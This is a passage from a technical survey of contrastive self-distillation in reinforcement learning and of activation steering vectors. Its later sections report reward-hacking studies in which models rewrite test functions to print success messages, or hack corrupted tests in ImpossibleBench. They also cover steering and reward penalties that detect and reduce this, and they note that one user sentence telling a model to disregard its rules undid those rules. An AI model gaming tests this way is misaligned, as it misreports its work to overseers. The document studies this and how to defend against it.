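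Some of this imbalance would probably occur with any change of prompt. After "6 × 7 =", the digits are nearly certain in both branches, so their log-probabilities can't differ much, whereas many words could open the next sentence. The direction of the shift is more worrying, because it can penalize useful steps. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports a difference of −12.7 for a "but" that signalled self-correction in a rollout that reached the right answer. The word was about 330,000 times less probable with the solution in view. Seeing the solution removes the reason to double-check, which the model should still do when it doesn't know the answer. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) describes an earlier study with a similar result, in which much of the signal fell on stopwords and punctuation and the loss per token didn't distinguish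 correct rollouts from incorrect ones.

One remedy is to subtract the influence of the solution's text. *Purified OPSD* (2026) adds a branch that receives only the solution, then removes that branch's contribution from the training signal. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) compared this with the standard method on several sizes of Qwen3. After 100 training steps, the standard method lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 3.6 points, while the purified method raised it by 0.7 to 1.9 points.

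### How RLCSD builds its signal

Pan and colleagues use a wrong solution instead. Their method, RLCSD, starts like GRPO. The model writes eight rollouts for a question, and the verifier sorts them into correct and incorrect. If all eight have the same result, the method skips the question, since the model would learn nothing from it under GRPO either.

The positive branch then gets a correct solution, which in the main experiments comes from the dataset. The negative branch gets one of the model's failed rollouts in the same template, which presents it as correct. Anything the model does only because it has a solution to follow should therefore appear in both branches and cancel out.

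A single wrong solution makes an unreliable negative branch. If it also computes 7 × 8 as 54, it makes "54" probable, and the difference is strongly negative, as it should be. If it fails somewhere else, it gives "54" no support, and the difference can take either sign. RLCSD therefore averages the token's probability over K = 4 wrong solutions:

$$d_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, s_+, y_{<t}) - \log \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi(y_t \mid x, s_-^{(k)}, y_{<t}).$$

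Suppose "54" has probability 0.6 under the one wrong solution that shares the slip, and 0.02 under the other three and under the correct solution. The average over the four wrong solutions is 0.165, and the difference is log(0.02/0.165) = −2.1, so one matching error among the four is enough to detect the slip. Averaging the four log-probabilities instead would have given only −0.85.

Pan and colleagues checked how often the average difference over a failed rollout was positive, which would encourage the failure. It was positive for 51% of failed rollouts when they used one wrong solution and for under 8% when they used averaging. This comparison overstates the benefit of averaging because a judge model had picked the single solution to be as unlike the rollout as possible. The effect on final accuracy is clearer. With Qwen3-8B, the AIME 2025 score rose from 66.9% with one wrong solution to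 68.9% with two and 69.7% with four.

The method also excludes the rollout it is scoring from the pool of solutions. Otherwise the model could copy the text from its prompt. When Pan and colleagues left correct rollouts in the pool while scoring them, the share of tokens with near-certain probability rose by roughly 30%, which hides the distinctions the method is meant to detect.

A few tokens have extreme differences, so the next step limits them:

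$$r_t = 0.5 \tanh(d_t / 1.3).$$

The −2.1 for "54" becomes an r_t of −0.46, and r_t always stays within ±0.5. The method ignores values of r_t within 0.02 of zero, which leaves 20% to 30% of the tokens. For each of these, it adds r_t to the rollout's advantage, stopping at zero so that the result never has the opposite sign to the verifier's. In a failed rollout with an advantage of −1, "54" ends up at −1.46, while a step that the correct solution supports might end up at −0.6. With eight rollouts, an advantage is within 0.5 of zero only when seven of the eight had the same result, so in all other cases the limit on r_t is enough to keep the sign from changing.

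Finally, the loss averages the adjusted tokens and the remaining tokens separately, and gives the first average half the weight of the second. If the adjusted tokens make up 28% of a rollout, each counts about 1.3 times as much as an unadjusted token. In a single average over all tokens, the unadjusted majority would dominate.

### Results and the plug-in test

The next table gives average accuracy in percent on three mathematics competitions and on Knights and Knaves, a type of logic puzzle about who is lying:

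| Model | Math: untrained | GRPO | RLCSD | Logic: untrained | GRPO | RLCSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.9 | 55.1 | 56.5 | 47.6 | 53.1 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 60.1 | 63.1 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.6 | 78.6 | 79.1 | 59.6 | 66.0 | 69.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 77.3 | 79.0 | 79.1 | 56.2 | 61.2 | 66.1 |

RLCSD beats GRPO by 3.3 to 7.4 points in logic but by only 0.1 to 1.4 in mathematics. Four methods that show the model only correct solutions, including OPSD and RLSD, do worse than GRPO in mathematics with every model. Their responses also get shorter during training, while RLCSD's stay the same length. On two agent tests, one in a simulated household and one in a web shop, RLCSD leads GRPO by less than one point.

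The gain in mathematics looks fragile. On Qwen3-4B, using one wrong solution instead of four lowers the score from 78.4 to 76.8, and so does letting a rollout serve as its own hint. Averaging all tokens gives 76.4. GRPO scores 77.0, so any one of these changes removes the gain. Using the difference alone, without the verifier's advantage, gives 75.7 in mathematics and 62.4 in logic, also below GRPO. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) separates the signal into attraction to the correct solution and repulsion from the incorrect one, and notes that RLCSD combines the contrast with a verified reward. Pan and colleagues' test of the contrast alone suggests that it can't yet replace that reward.

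To isolate the subtraction, they ran three methods on Qwen3-4B with and without the wrong solutions:

| Method | Math: correct only | With contrast | Logic: correct only | With contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPSD | 76.2 | 77.2 | 61.9 | 62.8 |
| RLSD | 75.8 | 77.2 | 66.8 | 66.9 |
| RLCSD | 74.8 | 78.4 | 61.5 | 68.2 |

The contrast adds 3.6 points in mathematics and 6.7 in logic to RLCSD, but only 0.1 to 1.4 points to OPSD and RLSD. Part of RLCSD's gain makes up for a deficit, since without the contrast it scores 2.2 points below GRPO in mathematics and 1.6 below it in logic. With the contrast, RLCSD beats GRPO by 1.4 and 5.1 points. In mathematics, the contrast lifts OPSD and RLSD from below GRPO to 0.2 points above it. In logic, RLSD already beats GRPO by 3.7 points without the contrast, and contrasting with wrong solutions adds almost nothing.

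The subtraction therefore seems to contribute little unless the rest of the method suits it. RLCSD gives extra weight to tokens with large differences. This helps if those tokens carry the mathematics but hurts if they are mostly "wait" and "therefore", which would explain why removing the contrast hurts RLCSD most. RLSD fades out its adjustments over the first 50 training steps, so a better signal has little time to affect training. The contrast did help OPSD in another way, by preventing its training on logic puzzles from becoming unstable.

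This experiment doesn't show that the second solution has to be wrong. Another correct solution in the same template would also cancel the change in style, and comparing the two setups would show how much of the gain depends on correctness.

### How different right and wrong solutions are

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) come close to that comparison in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*. They trained small Qwen models by self-distillation, showing them either correct or incorrect solutions from a larger model. Both kinds of solution raised average accuracy in text-only mathematics by 1.95 points. For problems with images, correct solutions added 3.7 points and incorrect ones 3.0.

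They then measured the direction in which different solutions would push the model's predictions on the same rollouts. The table shows how well each direction agrees with that of a correct solution in text-only mathematics. A cosine of 1 means identical directions, and 0 means unrelated ones:

| Solution in the prompt | Whole rollout | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| A second correct solution | 0.89 | 0.94 |
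| An incorrect solution | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| The correct solution with a wrong final answer | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| A correct solution to another problem | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Even a solution to a different problem has an effect in largely the same direction, so much of the effect comes from the prompt's format. This supports Pan and colleagues' reason for subtracting, since both branches share a large shift unrelated to correctness.

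It also suggests that the remainder is mostly unrelated to correctness. For two pushes of equal size, the squared length of their difference is proportional to 1 minus their cosine similarity, which is 0.14 for a correct and an incorrect solution and 0.11 for two correct ones. By this rough measure, almost four fifths of the remainder would exist even if both solutions were correct, because two solutions also differ in approach and wording. RLCSD's averaging reduces this noise in the negative branch, but its positive branch still depends on one solution. *Can We Trust the Teacher?* (2026) shows algebraically that such branch-specific errors can remain after the subtraction.

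The figures may understate the value of a wrong solution in RLCSD. Most text rollouts hit the 1,024-token limit before giving an answer, and right and wrong solutions diverge most near the end. The wrong solutions also came from a strong model on problems it could sometimes solve, so many were probably nearly right.

The shared part also includes useful information. The models learned from the larger model's incorrect solutions, so those solutions must have had something useful in common with the correct ones, and contrasting the two would subtract it.

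Showing only the final answers of two solutions reduces irrelevant differences between them. *CEPO* (Heakl, Shaker and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics problems with images. It multiplies each token's advantage in a successful rollout by the ratio of the token's probabilities under the two answers, and in a failed rollout by the inverse ratio, keeping this factor between 0.5 and 1.5. A filler word that is about equally likely under both answers has a ratio near 1, so its advantage barely changes.

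With a 2-billion-parameter model, short hints worked best:

| Correct hint | Wrong hint | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full rollout | Full rollout | 42.0 |
| Reference answer | Full rollout | 42.7 |
| Reference answer | Answer only | 43.4 |
| None (GRPO) | None (GRPO) | 41.2 |

RLSD, which lacks the wrong hint, scored 40.1 with this model. With a 4-billion-parameter model, RLSD scored 58.5 and CEPO scored 60.6. But CEPO's learning rate was five times that of every other method, which could account for much of its lead in a run of only 50 steps. Heakl and colleagues did not report results for GRPO or RLSD at the higher rate. The comparison between kinds of hint is less affected by this problem, but the differences between them are small.

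### Weighting tokens by how much the prompts disagree

Li and colleagues avoid solutions altogether. In their method, GCPO (Guidance Contrastive Policy Optimization), the positive branch sees the ordinary question, and the negative branch sees the question plus a request for a wrong answer. For image generators, the negative prompt is empty, as in classifier-free guidance. GCPO compares the two branches' entire predictions at each position:

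$$k_t = \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x_+, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x_-, y_{<t})\big).$$

This divergence is never negative, so its sign can't show whether a token is desired or undesired. It also depends only on the text before the token, so after "7 × 8 =" the value is the same whether the model writes 54 or 56. GCPO can therefore find positions where the choice of token may matter, but only the verifier determines whether training encourages or discourages that choice.

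The raw divergences vary enormously, and the first token often has one of the largest. GCPO replaces each value with its rank within the response, scaled from 0 to 1, and multiplies the advantage by that rank. If five tokens have divergences of 0.001, 0.002, 0.01, 0.5 and 20, their weights become 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Scaling the raw values linearly from 0 to 1 would instead give the fourth token a weight of 0.025 and the first three less than 0.001. On MM12K, a set of mathematics problems with images, a model trained with ranks scored 83.1%, compared with 62.5% for one trained with linear scaling.

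Ranks also hide whether the prompts disagree at all. The weights always spread from 0 to 1, even if the largest divergence in the response is tiny. Li and colleagues found that models with about a billion parameters may still answer correctly when asked for a wrong answer. The ranks would then mostly reflect noise.

They tested several negative prompts with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MM12K:

| Negative branch | Accuracy |
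|---|---|
| No prompt | 76.9 |
| Question without the image | 81.4 |
| "Answer the question" | 82.3 |
| Question with a partly hidden image | 82.8 |
| Question plus a request for a wrong answer | 83.1 |

The same training with equal weights for all tokens scored 82.1%. Weighting tokens using the request for a wrong answer therefore adds 1.0 point over equal weights and 0.8 points over using a neutral prompt. The divergence's lack of a sign hardly matters here, since the model scored 82.9% with the ordinary log-ratio, which has a sign.

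The gains are larger on other tests. The next table gives averages over five sets of problems with images. All three methods use DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and VPPO is an earlier method that hides parts of the image and trains only on the 40% of tokens that depend most on it:

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO, equal weights | 52.7 | 61.3 |
| VPPO | 54.7 | 67.0 |
| GCPO | 55.1 | 68.1 |

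Most of the improvement comes from focusing on tokens that react to some change in the input. The last 0.4 to 1.1 points come from the smoother weights combined with asking for a wrong answer instead of hiding part of the image. In image generation, where the negative prompt is empty, GCPO raised Janus-Pro-7B's GenEval score from 0.80 to 0.89, while GRPO raised it to 0.85.

### Comparing an answer-informed prompt with the plain one

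Xu and colleagues use their token-level test of correctness in Contrastive Policy Optimization, which adds 0.025 × d_t to the advantage. Here d_t is the ordinary self-distillation difference, with a reference answer as the shown solution. No prompt shows a wrong solution or asks for a wrong answer. If the added term works against the verifier, it can cancel at most half of the advantage.

When all rollouts for a question have the same result, the advantage is zero and the difference alone determines the update. RLCSD skips such questions, but Xu and colleagues found that training only on them raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over seven tests from 62.3% to 64.5%. The scores in this paragraph count a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. With all training questions, the method reached 70.2%, compared with 62.5% for GRPO. Three repeated runs of each method averaged 69.4%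 and 62.4%, with standard deviations below one point, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

Since nothing cancels the change in style, the method should have the same bias that Pan and colleagues found. Yet its responses grew longer during training, whereas theirs shrank when the model saw only correct solutions. One likely reason is that the prompt tells the model to reason in the first person, as if solving the problem in real time, and to include checks and corrections without revealing that it has the answer. This should counteract the tendency to skip words like "wait". But the plain prompt contains no such instructions, so the difference also includes their effect on style. The longer responses may therefore reflect a style bias in the opposite direction that happens to be useful.

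The models and settings also differ. Pan and colleagues trained reasoning models that already double-checked their work at length, so that behavior could decline during training. Xu and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a base model. Their adjustment is also about 15 times weaker than RLCSD's for small differences.

Individual tokens don't settle whether the difference reflects correctness or approach. Xu and colleagues listed the 100 tokens with the largest differences and the 100 where the model was most uncertain, and the lists overlapped by 76%. Tokens only on the first list included "python", "output", "tau" and "equiv", while those only on the second included "Please" and "Consider". The researchers interpret this as a focus on correctness. But "python" could stand out because the model tends to write code and the reference answer doesn't, which is a difference in approach.

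Their comparison of prompts is more informative. The averages are over the same seven tests:

| Positive branch | Average |
|---|---|
| Reference answer with the first-person instructions | 70.2 |
| Reference answer as an earlier turn of the conversation | 66.4 |
| A solved example of an unrelated problem | 64.4 |
| No second branch (GRPO) | 62.5 |

The two prompts at the top contain the same reference answer, but changing how it is presented lowers the score by 3.8 points, about half of the gain over GRPO. A prompt with an unrelated example still beats GRPO by 1.9 points, even though the example can't show which tokens are correct for this question. Giving the answer to the right problem instead adds another 2.0 points. Except for the full method and GRPO, these are single runs, so the exact split is uncertain, but the results suggest that much of the benefit depends on how the positive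 prompt makes the model write. Xu and colleagues did not test this directly by putting a wrong reference answer into the same first-person prompt.

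## Activation differences as steering vectors and training penalties

Opposing prompts also produce different activations in a model, and subtracting one set from the other gives a direction in the model's activation space. Researchers use these directions to change what a model writes, to measure what it is doing, and more recently to adjust rewards during training.

### From opposing prompts to a direction

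For every token, a language model passes a list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, from layer to layer. In GPT-2 XL the list has 1,600 numbers. Each layer computes an update from the list and adds it to the list, and the model predicts the next token from the final version. The list at any layer is a point in a 1,600-dimensional space, so the difference between two lists has a length and a direction.

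Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, used this gap in its simplest form. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at one layer, and added a multiple of the result, a *steering vector*, to the model's activations as it processed a new prompt. This changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen" to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A vector for weddings raised the share of GPT-2 XL's completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%.

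A vector from a single pair contains every difference between the two prompts, including accidental ones. *Contrastive activation addition* averages over hundreds of pairs to reduce this noise. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built the pairs from multiple-choice questions. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. To get a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the positive text ends in "A" and the negative text in "B". The vector is the mean difference

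$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[a(q_i, c_i^+) - a(q_i, c_i^-)\big],$$

where a(q, c) is the activation at the answer letter c after question q.

The table shows the average probability that Llama 2 13B gave to the answer displaying each behaviour, over 50 new questions. In the last two columns, a system prompt also asked for the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | Prompt only | Prompt and vector |
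|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

For the first three behaviours, the vector has a larger effect than the prompt, and using both has a larger effect than using either alone. For sycophancy, either adding or subtracting the vector lowers the probability slightly.

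### Adding the vector or projecting onto it

Steering replaces an activation h with h + λv, where λ sets the strength and plays the part of the guidance weight. The same vector can also score a text. The program runs the model on the text once, takes an activation h and computes its projection onto v. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations on the positive and negative examples, then

$$h \cdot v = h \cdot \mu_+ - h \cdot \mu_-,$$

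so the projection is a difference score. It measures how much better the activation matches the average positive example than the average negative one.

Here too, some errors cancel and others stay. Suppose activations had just three coordinates, for harmlessness, length and formality. (Real models don't arrange features this neatly.) If the positive examples average (2, 5, 3) and the negative ones (−1, 5, 1), then v = (3, 0, 2). Length drops out because both sets have the same average length, but formality stays because the positive examples happen to be more formal. If texts are scored by their dot product with v, a text at (1, 9, 4) scores 11, while a more harmless but casual one at (3, 2, 0) scores 9.

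Researchers' prompt pairs often contain such accidental differences. For formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs a positive example asking for a professional email about quarterly performance with a negative one asking for a text message to a friend about how the quarter went. These prompts also differ in medium and audience, and averaging over more pairs of the same kind would not remove those differences.

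### What the mean difference captures

Panickssery and colleagues argue that their format avoids this problem because the two texts differ only in the final letter, so everything else cancels. However, the effect of the letter itself does not cancel. Activations always formed separate clusters for "A" and "B", and clusters for the behaviour appeared only about a third of the way through the layers.

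Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomised which letter stood for the wanted answer, so that the letter's effect would cancel when the activation differences were averaged. They tested 40 sets of questions on Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, using steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they measured how steeply the preference for the wanted answer rose with the strength. In several sets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions, meaning that steering towards the behaviour made the model less likely to show it. Earlier work had mostly reported average results, which hide these reversals.

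Even with balanced data, the vector worked much better in some question sets when the wanted answer was "A", and in others when it was "B". Many sets had a similar bias towards "Yes". Balancing removes the letter from the vector, but it can't make the model respond to the vector equally for both letters. Tan and colleagues found that these biases explained much of the variation between questions in some sets, while in others most of it remained unexplained. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked under a different system or user prompt, though somewhat less well on average.

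*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering is predictably more reliable when the differences from individual pairs point in similar directions and the positive and negative activations form clearly separate groups. Both conditions are easy to check before using a vector, but neither can show that the vector represents the intended trait. An unintended difference that is consistent across pairs, such as the more formal tone in the example above, would also meet both conditions.

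In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), a model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The steering vector is meant to capture good reasoning by contrasting examples the model gets right with ones it gets wrong. If nearly all the mistakes fall on one type of example, the mean difference mostly captures a preference for one of the two labels. Using principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, didn't help, and the resulting vector reduced accuracy on entailment examples to 44.2%. One remedy the paper lists is to balance right and wrong answers within each label before subtracting.

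### Searching for truth without labels

Sometimes the mean difference is the unwanted part. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to tell from a model's activations, without labelled examples, whether it represents a statement as true. They turned each yes-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The texts in each pair differ in their last word and in whether they are true. Because "Yes" is right for some questions and "No" for others, the difference in truth largely averages out across pairs, leaving a mean difference that mostly reflects the last word.

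Burns and colleagues therefore subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. They then trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads activations, to give each text a probability p of being true. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, minimises

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term of the probe's training loss requires the probabilities of the two opposite answers to add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from meeting that requirement trivially by giving both 0.5. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When misleading examples in the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, the probe's accuracy stayed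 above 80%.

Many features besides truth meet the loss's consistency requirement. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the loss perfectly. For example, if f is 1 for questions about animals and 0 for all others, a probe with p(x⁺) = f and p(x⁻) = 1 − f makes both terms of the loss exactly zero, although it detects only whether a question is about animals.

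This happened in their experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film-review prompts for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy at recognising positive reviews fell to chance. PCA on the differences separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts instead, and so did many runs of contrast-consistent search. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the film, and the methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review.

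The added word survived in the activation differences even though it was the same in both texts of a pair, so it can't have added the same amount to both activations. It must have changed how the model represented "positive" relative to "negative". Identical wording in both branches therefore doesn't guarantee a shared bias. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the related point that the normalisation removes the most prominent difference between the texts and leaves the second most prominent, whatever that is.

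### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues automated the writing of opposing prompts in 2025. In their method, a language model takes a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and writes instructions that ask for the trait, instructions that ask for its opposite, and questions to test them on. The difference between the average activations under the two kinds of instruction is called a *persona vector*. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adapts the method to the base model OLMo-3 7B and combines 20 prompts with five phrasings of the instruction, so a trait's vector depends less on any one wording.

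The procedure can fail if the model doesn't express the trait when prompted to. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found traits for which the procedure produced no usable vector. A vector taken from a related fine-tuned version of the model could recover some of these traits. Refusals are a likely cause of the failures, because a model that refuses under the positive prompt produces no positive examples.

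Developers can project a model's activations onto a persona vector to see whether fine-tuning is shifting its personality. They can also limit the shift with *preventative steering*, which adds the unwanted trait's vector to the activations while the model trains on data that would teach it the trait. Because the vector already produces the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it. Developers stop adding the vector after training.

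*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested preventative steering. Fine-tuning on trait data alone raised trait expression from 4–34% to 89–100%. Preventative steering kept the text coherent but only partly suppressed the trait. Subtracting the vector during generation pushed the trait below 6%, though in one case coherence fell to 40%. The two results aren't comparable, because subtraction was applied to the original models, which had never learned the trait from the data. Persona vectors also seem to overlap with whatever controls refusals. In these tests the overlap made the models safer in most cases, but each result comes from a single run.

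### A shortcut direction inside GRPO

*VSPO* (2026) brings steering into GRPO by using the variation that steering creates among rollouts. A steering vector can also be used in the reward to penalize rollouts that score high for an unwanted concept. Wu and Tang (2026) did this in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, with small models that could cheat on programming problems.

Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini, with 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard LeetCode problems. A program earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed all the tests. The models had write access to the function that runs the tests, although no prompt told them to use it. Training went through the same three phases in all five repetitions. For about ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own programs failed the new tests too. They then tried to solve the problems honestly,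 with little success. From about step 25, they returned to cheating and replaced the tests with a line that prints a success message. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count in each update, the models returned to cheating sooner, which supports their view that models do so because they earn too little reward from honest solutions.

To detect the cheating, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences for each of three concepts: shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated. None of the sentences concern programming. In one shortcut pair, about a support team that earns credit for closed tickets, the positive sentence describes a plan to close tickets without fixing anything, and the negative one describes a plan to fix the underlying problem. For each concept, they used 60 pairs to compute a direction, the mean difference between the positive and negative sentences' activations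 at the last token, in layers 60% to 75% of the way through the model. On the other 20 pairs, the positive sentence always scored higher. The directions barely changed during training, with cosine similarities of at least 0.99 between those computed before and after.

Perfect accuracy on held-out pairs is weaker evidence than it sounds, because those pairs come from the same source as the rest. In all three shortcut pairs printed in the paper, the positive sentence says "so I can" and the negative one says "so I should". A direction that captured only this difference could pass the test. The shortcut score also rose along with cheating on programming problems, which is more convincing because that wording has no obvious role there. The other two directions followed cheating less closely, which is unsurprising because the printed shortcut sentences describe gaming a metric or an evaluator,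 nearly a definition of reward hacking.

The method, *Advantage Modification*, projects an activation from each rollout onto the shortcut direction to get a score s. It compares the score with those of the other rollouts for the same problem and lowers the reward r only if the score is above average:

$$z_i = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\max(\sigma_s,\, 0.1)},$$

$$\text{additive: } r_i' = r_i - \alpha \max(z_i, 0), \qquad \text{multiplicative: } r_i' = r_i\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z_i)\big) \text{ if } z_i > 0.$$

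Here σ_s is the standard deviation of the scores in the group, and σ(z) is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. GRPO then computes advantages from the reduced rewards. Applied to a successful hack with a reward of 3.5, the formulas give:

| z | Additive, α = 2 | Multiplicative, α = 1 | Multiplicative, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | −1.6 |
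| 2 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −2.7 |

The setting that worked best, multiplicative with α = 2, therefore makes the reward negative for every rollout that scores above average, even if its solution is correct. At α = 1, most hacks still get a higher reward than the 0.5 given to an honest program that compiles but fails. Phi-4-mini's cheating rate was 84.0% at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2, which is consistent with this difference in rewards.

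The paper does not make clear which activation the method scores. Its method description refers to "the prompt's last-token hidden states". A language model reads from left to right, so this activation is the same for all rollouts of one prompt. Every z would then be zero and the penalty would never apply. Elsewhere, the paper describes scoring each rollout's own activations. The penalty clearly had an effect, so the scored activations probably came from the response, but the paper links no code to confirm this.

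The next table shows how often the trained models cheated when they had write access, and how many test problems they solved without it, in percent. The judge penalty uses a language model's verdict instead of the direction, and suppression removes the shortcut direction from the activations while the model writes its rollouts:

| Method | Phi-4-mini: cheats | Solves | Llama-3.2-3B: cheats | Solves |
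|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Suppression during generation | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Additive penalty | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Judge penalty | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |

Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% of the problems after training without write access, so the multiplicative penalty preserved most of what the model could have learned. The method also worked on two newer models. On Qwen3-8B, it reduced cheating from 75.2% to 16.0% and raised the share of solved problems from 14.0% to 24.5%.

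The shortcut direction's 7-point lead over the judge is weaker evidence for the direction than it seems, because the form of the penalty has a much larger effect. The additive and multiplicative penalties use the same direction, yet their cheating rates for Phi-4-mini differ by 40 points. A fair comparison would put both signals into the same formula.

Because each score is relative to its group, the penalty also weakens when every rollout cheats. Rollouts with below-average scores then keep their full reward of 3.5, and GRPO makes them more likely. Wu and Tang made the penalty one-sided to avoid rewarding low scores, but GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so penalizing the other rollouts has much the same effect as rewarding the low-scoring ones.

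It also matters whether the score enters the reward or the loss. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compares the two. Loss penalties based on a mean difference or a linear probe eventually failed in all three runs, while using a linear probe's score to adjust the reward kept hacking near zero in all three. This is probably because a loss penalty trains the model to change the measured activations, whereas an adjusted reward only affects which rollouts become more probable.

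### Steering an agent away from a hack

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) steered a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, while it worked, without changing its weights. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, which corrupts the tests of programming problems so that only a hack can pass them. The model could take up to 120 turns per task, so its transcripts are long and full of material unrelated to hacking.

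A judge model marked the sentences in which Qwen planned a hack or declined one. For each kind, Meek and colleagues took the average activation and subtracted the average over the rest of the model's reasoning. The resulting hack and decline vectors pointed partly the same way, with a cosine of 0.35. Both kinds of sentence tend to occur when the model is about to stop thinking and act. Scaling the two vectors to equal length and subtracting the decline vector from the hack vector removes this common part and leaves a direction from declining to hacking.

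Some of the nuisance remains. Meek and colleagues separately measured a direction for nearness to the next action, and its cosine with the hacking direction was −0.24. Declining a hack usually means submitting a failing program, so finishing is more closely associated with declining than with hacking. Pushing the model away from hacking therefore also pushes it slightly towards finishing.

They compared ordinary steering with *activation capping*, which changes an activation only if its projection exceeds a threshold τ:

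$$h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\; h \cdot u - \tau)\,u,$$

where u is the hacking direction with length 1. At τ = −8, a projection of −3 drops to −8, and a projection of −10 stays where it is. The table shows results from 60 attempts per method, in percent, with one strength for each. An honest submission follows the task description even though it fails the corrupted tests:

| Method | Hacks | Honest submissions | Solves uncorrupted tasks |
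|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27 | 60 | 75 |
| Written rules against hacking | 2 | 78 | 77 |
| Mean difference, capped at −8 | 3 | 72 | 77 |
| Mean difference, subtracted at strength 6 | 0 | 78 | 77 |
| Optimised vector, added at strength 16 | 0 | 92 | 82 |

The optimised vector comes from gradient descent rather than subtraction. The optimisation made six fixed sentences about not cheating more probable and recorded hacking sentences less probable. With 60 attempts, most of the differences between the lower rows could be due to chance, as could the apparent gain in solved tasks.

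Written rules in the system prompt worked about as well as any vector. Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are more fragile, and one sentence from the user telling the model to disregard the rules undid most of their benefit. But the comparison doesn't include a steered model given the same sentence, so it doesn't show that steering would have resisted it better.

The mean-difference vector also reduced hacking on written questions outside programming, from 42% to 28%. When Meek and colleagues used the vector to steer the model towards hacking as it wrote short stories, the main characters lied more often. The vector evidently represents something broader than cheating on tests, perhaps dishonesty in general. This breadth helps it transfer to new tasks but makes its side effects harder to predict.

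### Editing the reward model

A mean difference can also correct the reward model. Many reward models compute their score as r = w · h, where h is the final activation for a response and w is a fixed vector of weights called the *reward head*. The score gap between a deceptive imitation and the good response it imitates is w · (h_hacked − h_good). If the imitation scores higher, the reward head must have a positive component along that difference.

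Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, remove this part without retraining. They built a benchmark of 1,203 such pairs, in which the bad response keeps the length and structure of the good one but adds a flaw, such as invented authority or missing caveats. For each reward model, they chose the three or four kinds of flaw in law, policy and compliance that fooled it most. They averaged the differences over the training pairs that fooled it, which gave one direction per flaw, and then changed the reward head to

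$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w,$$

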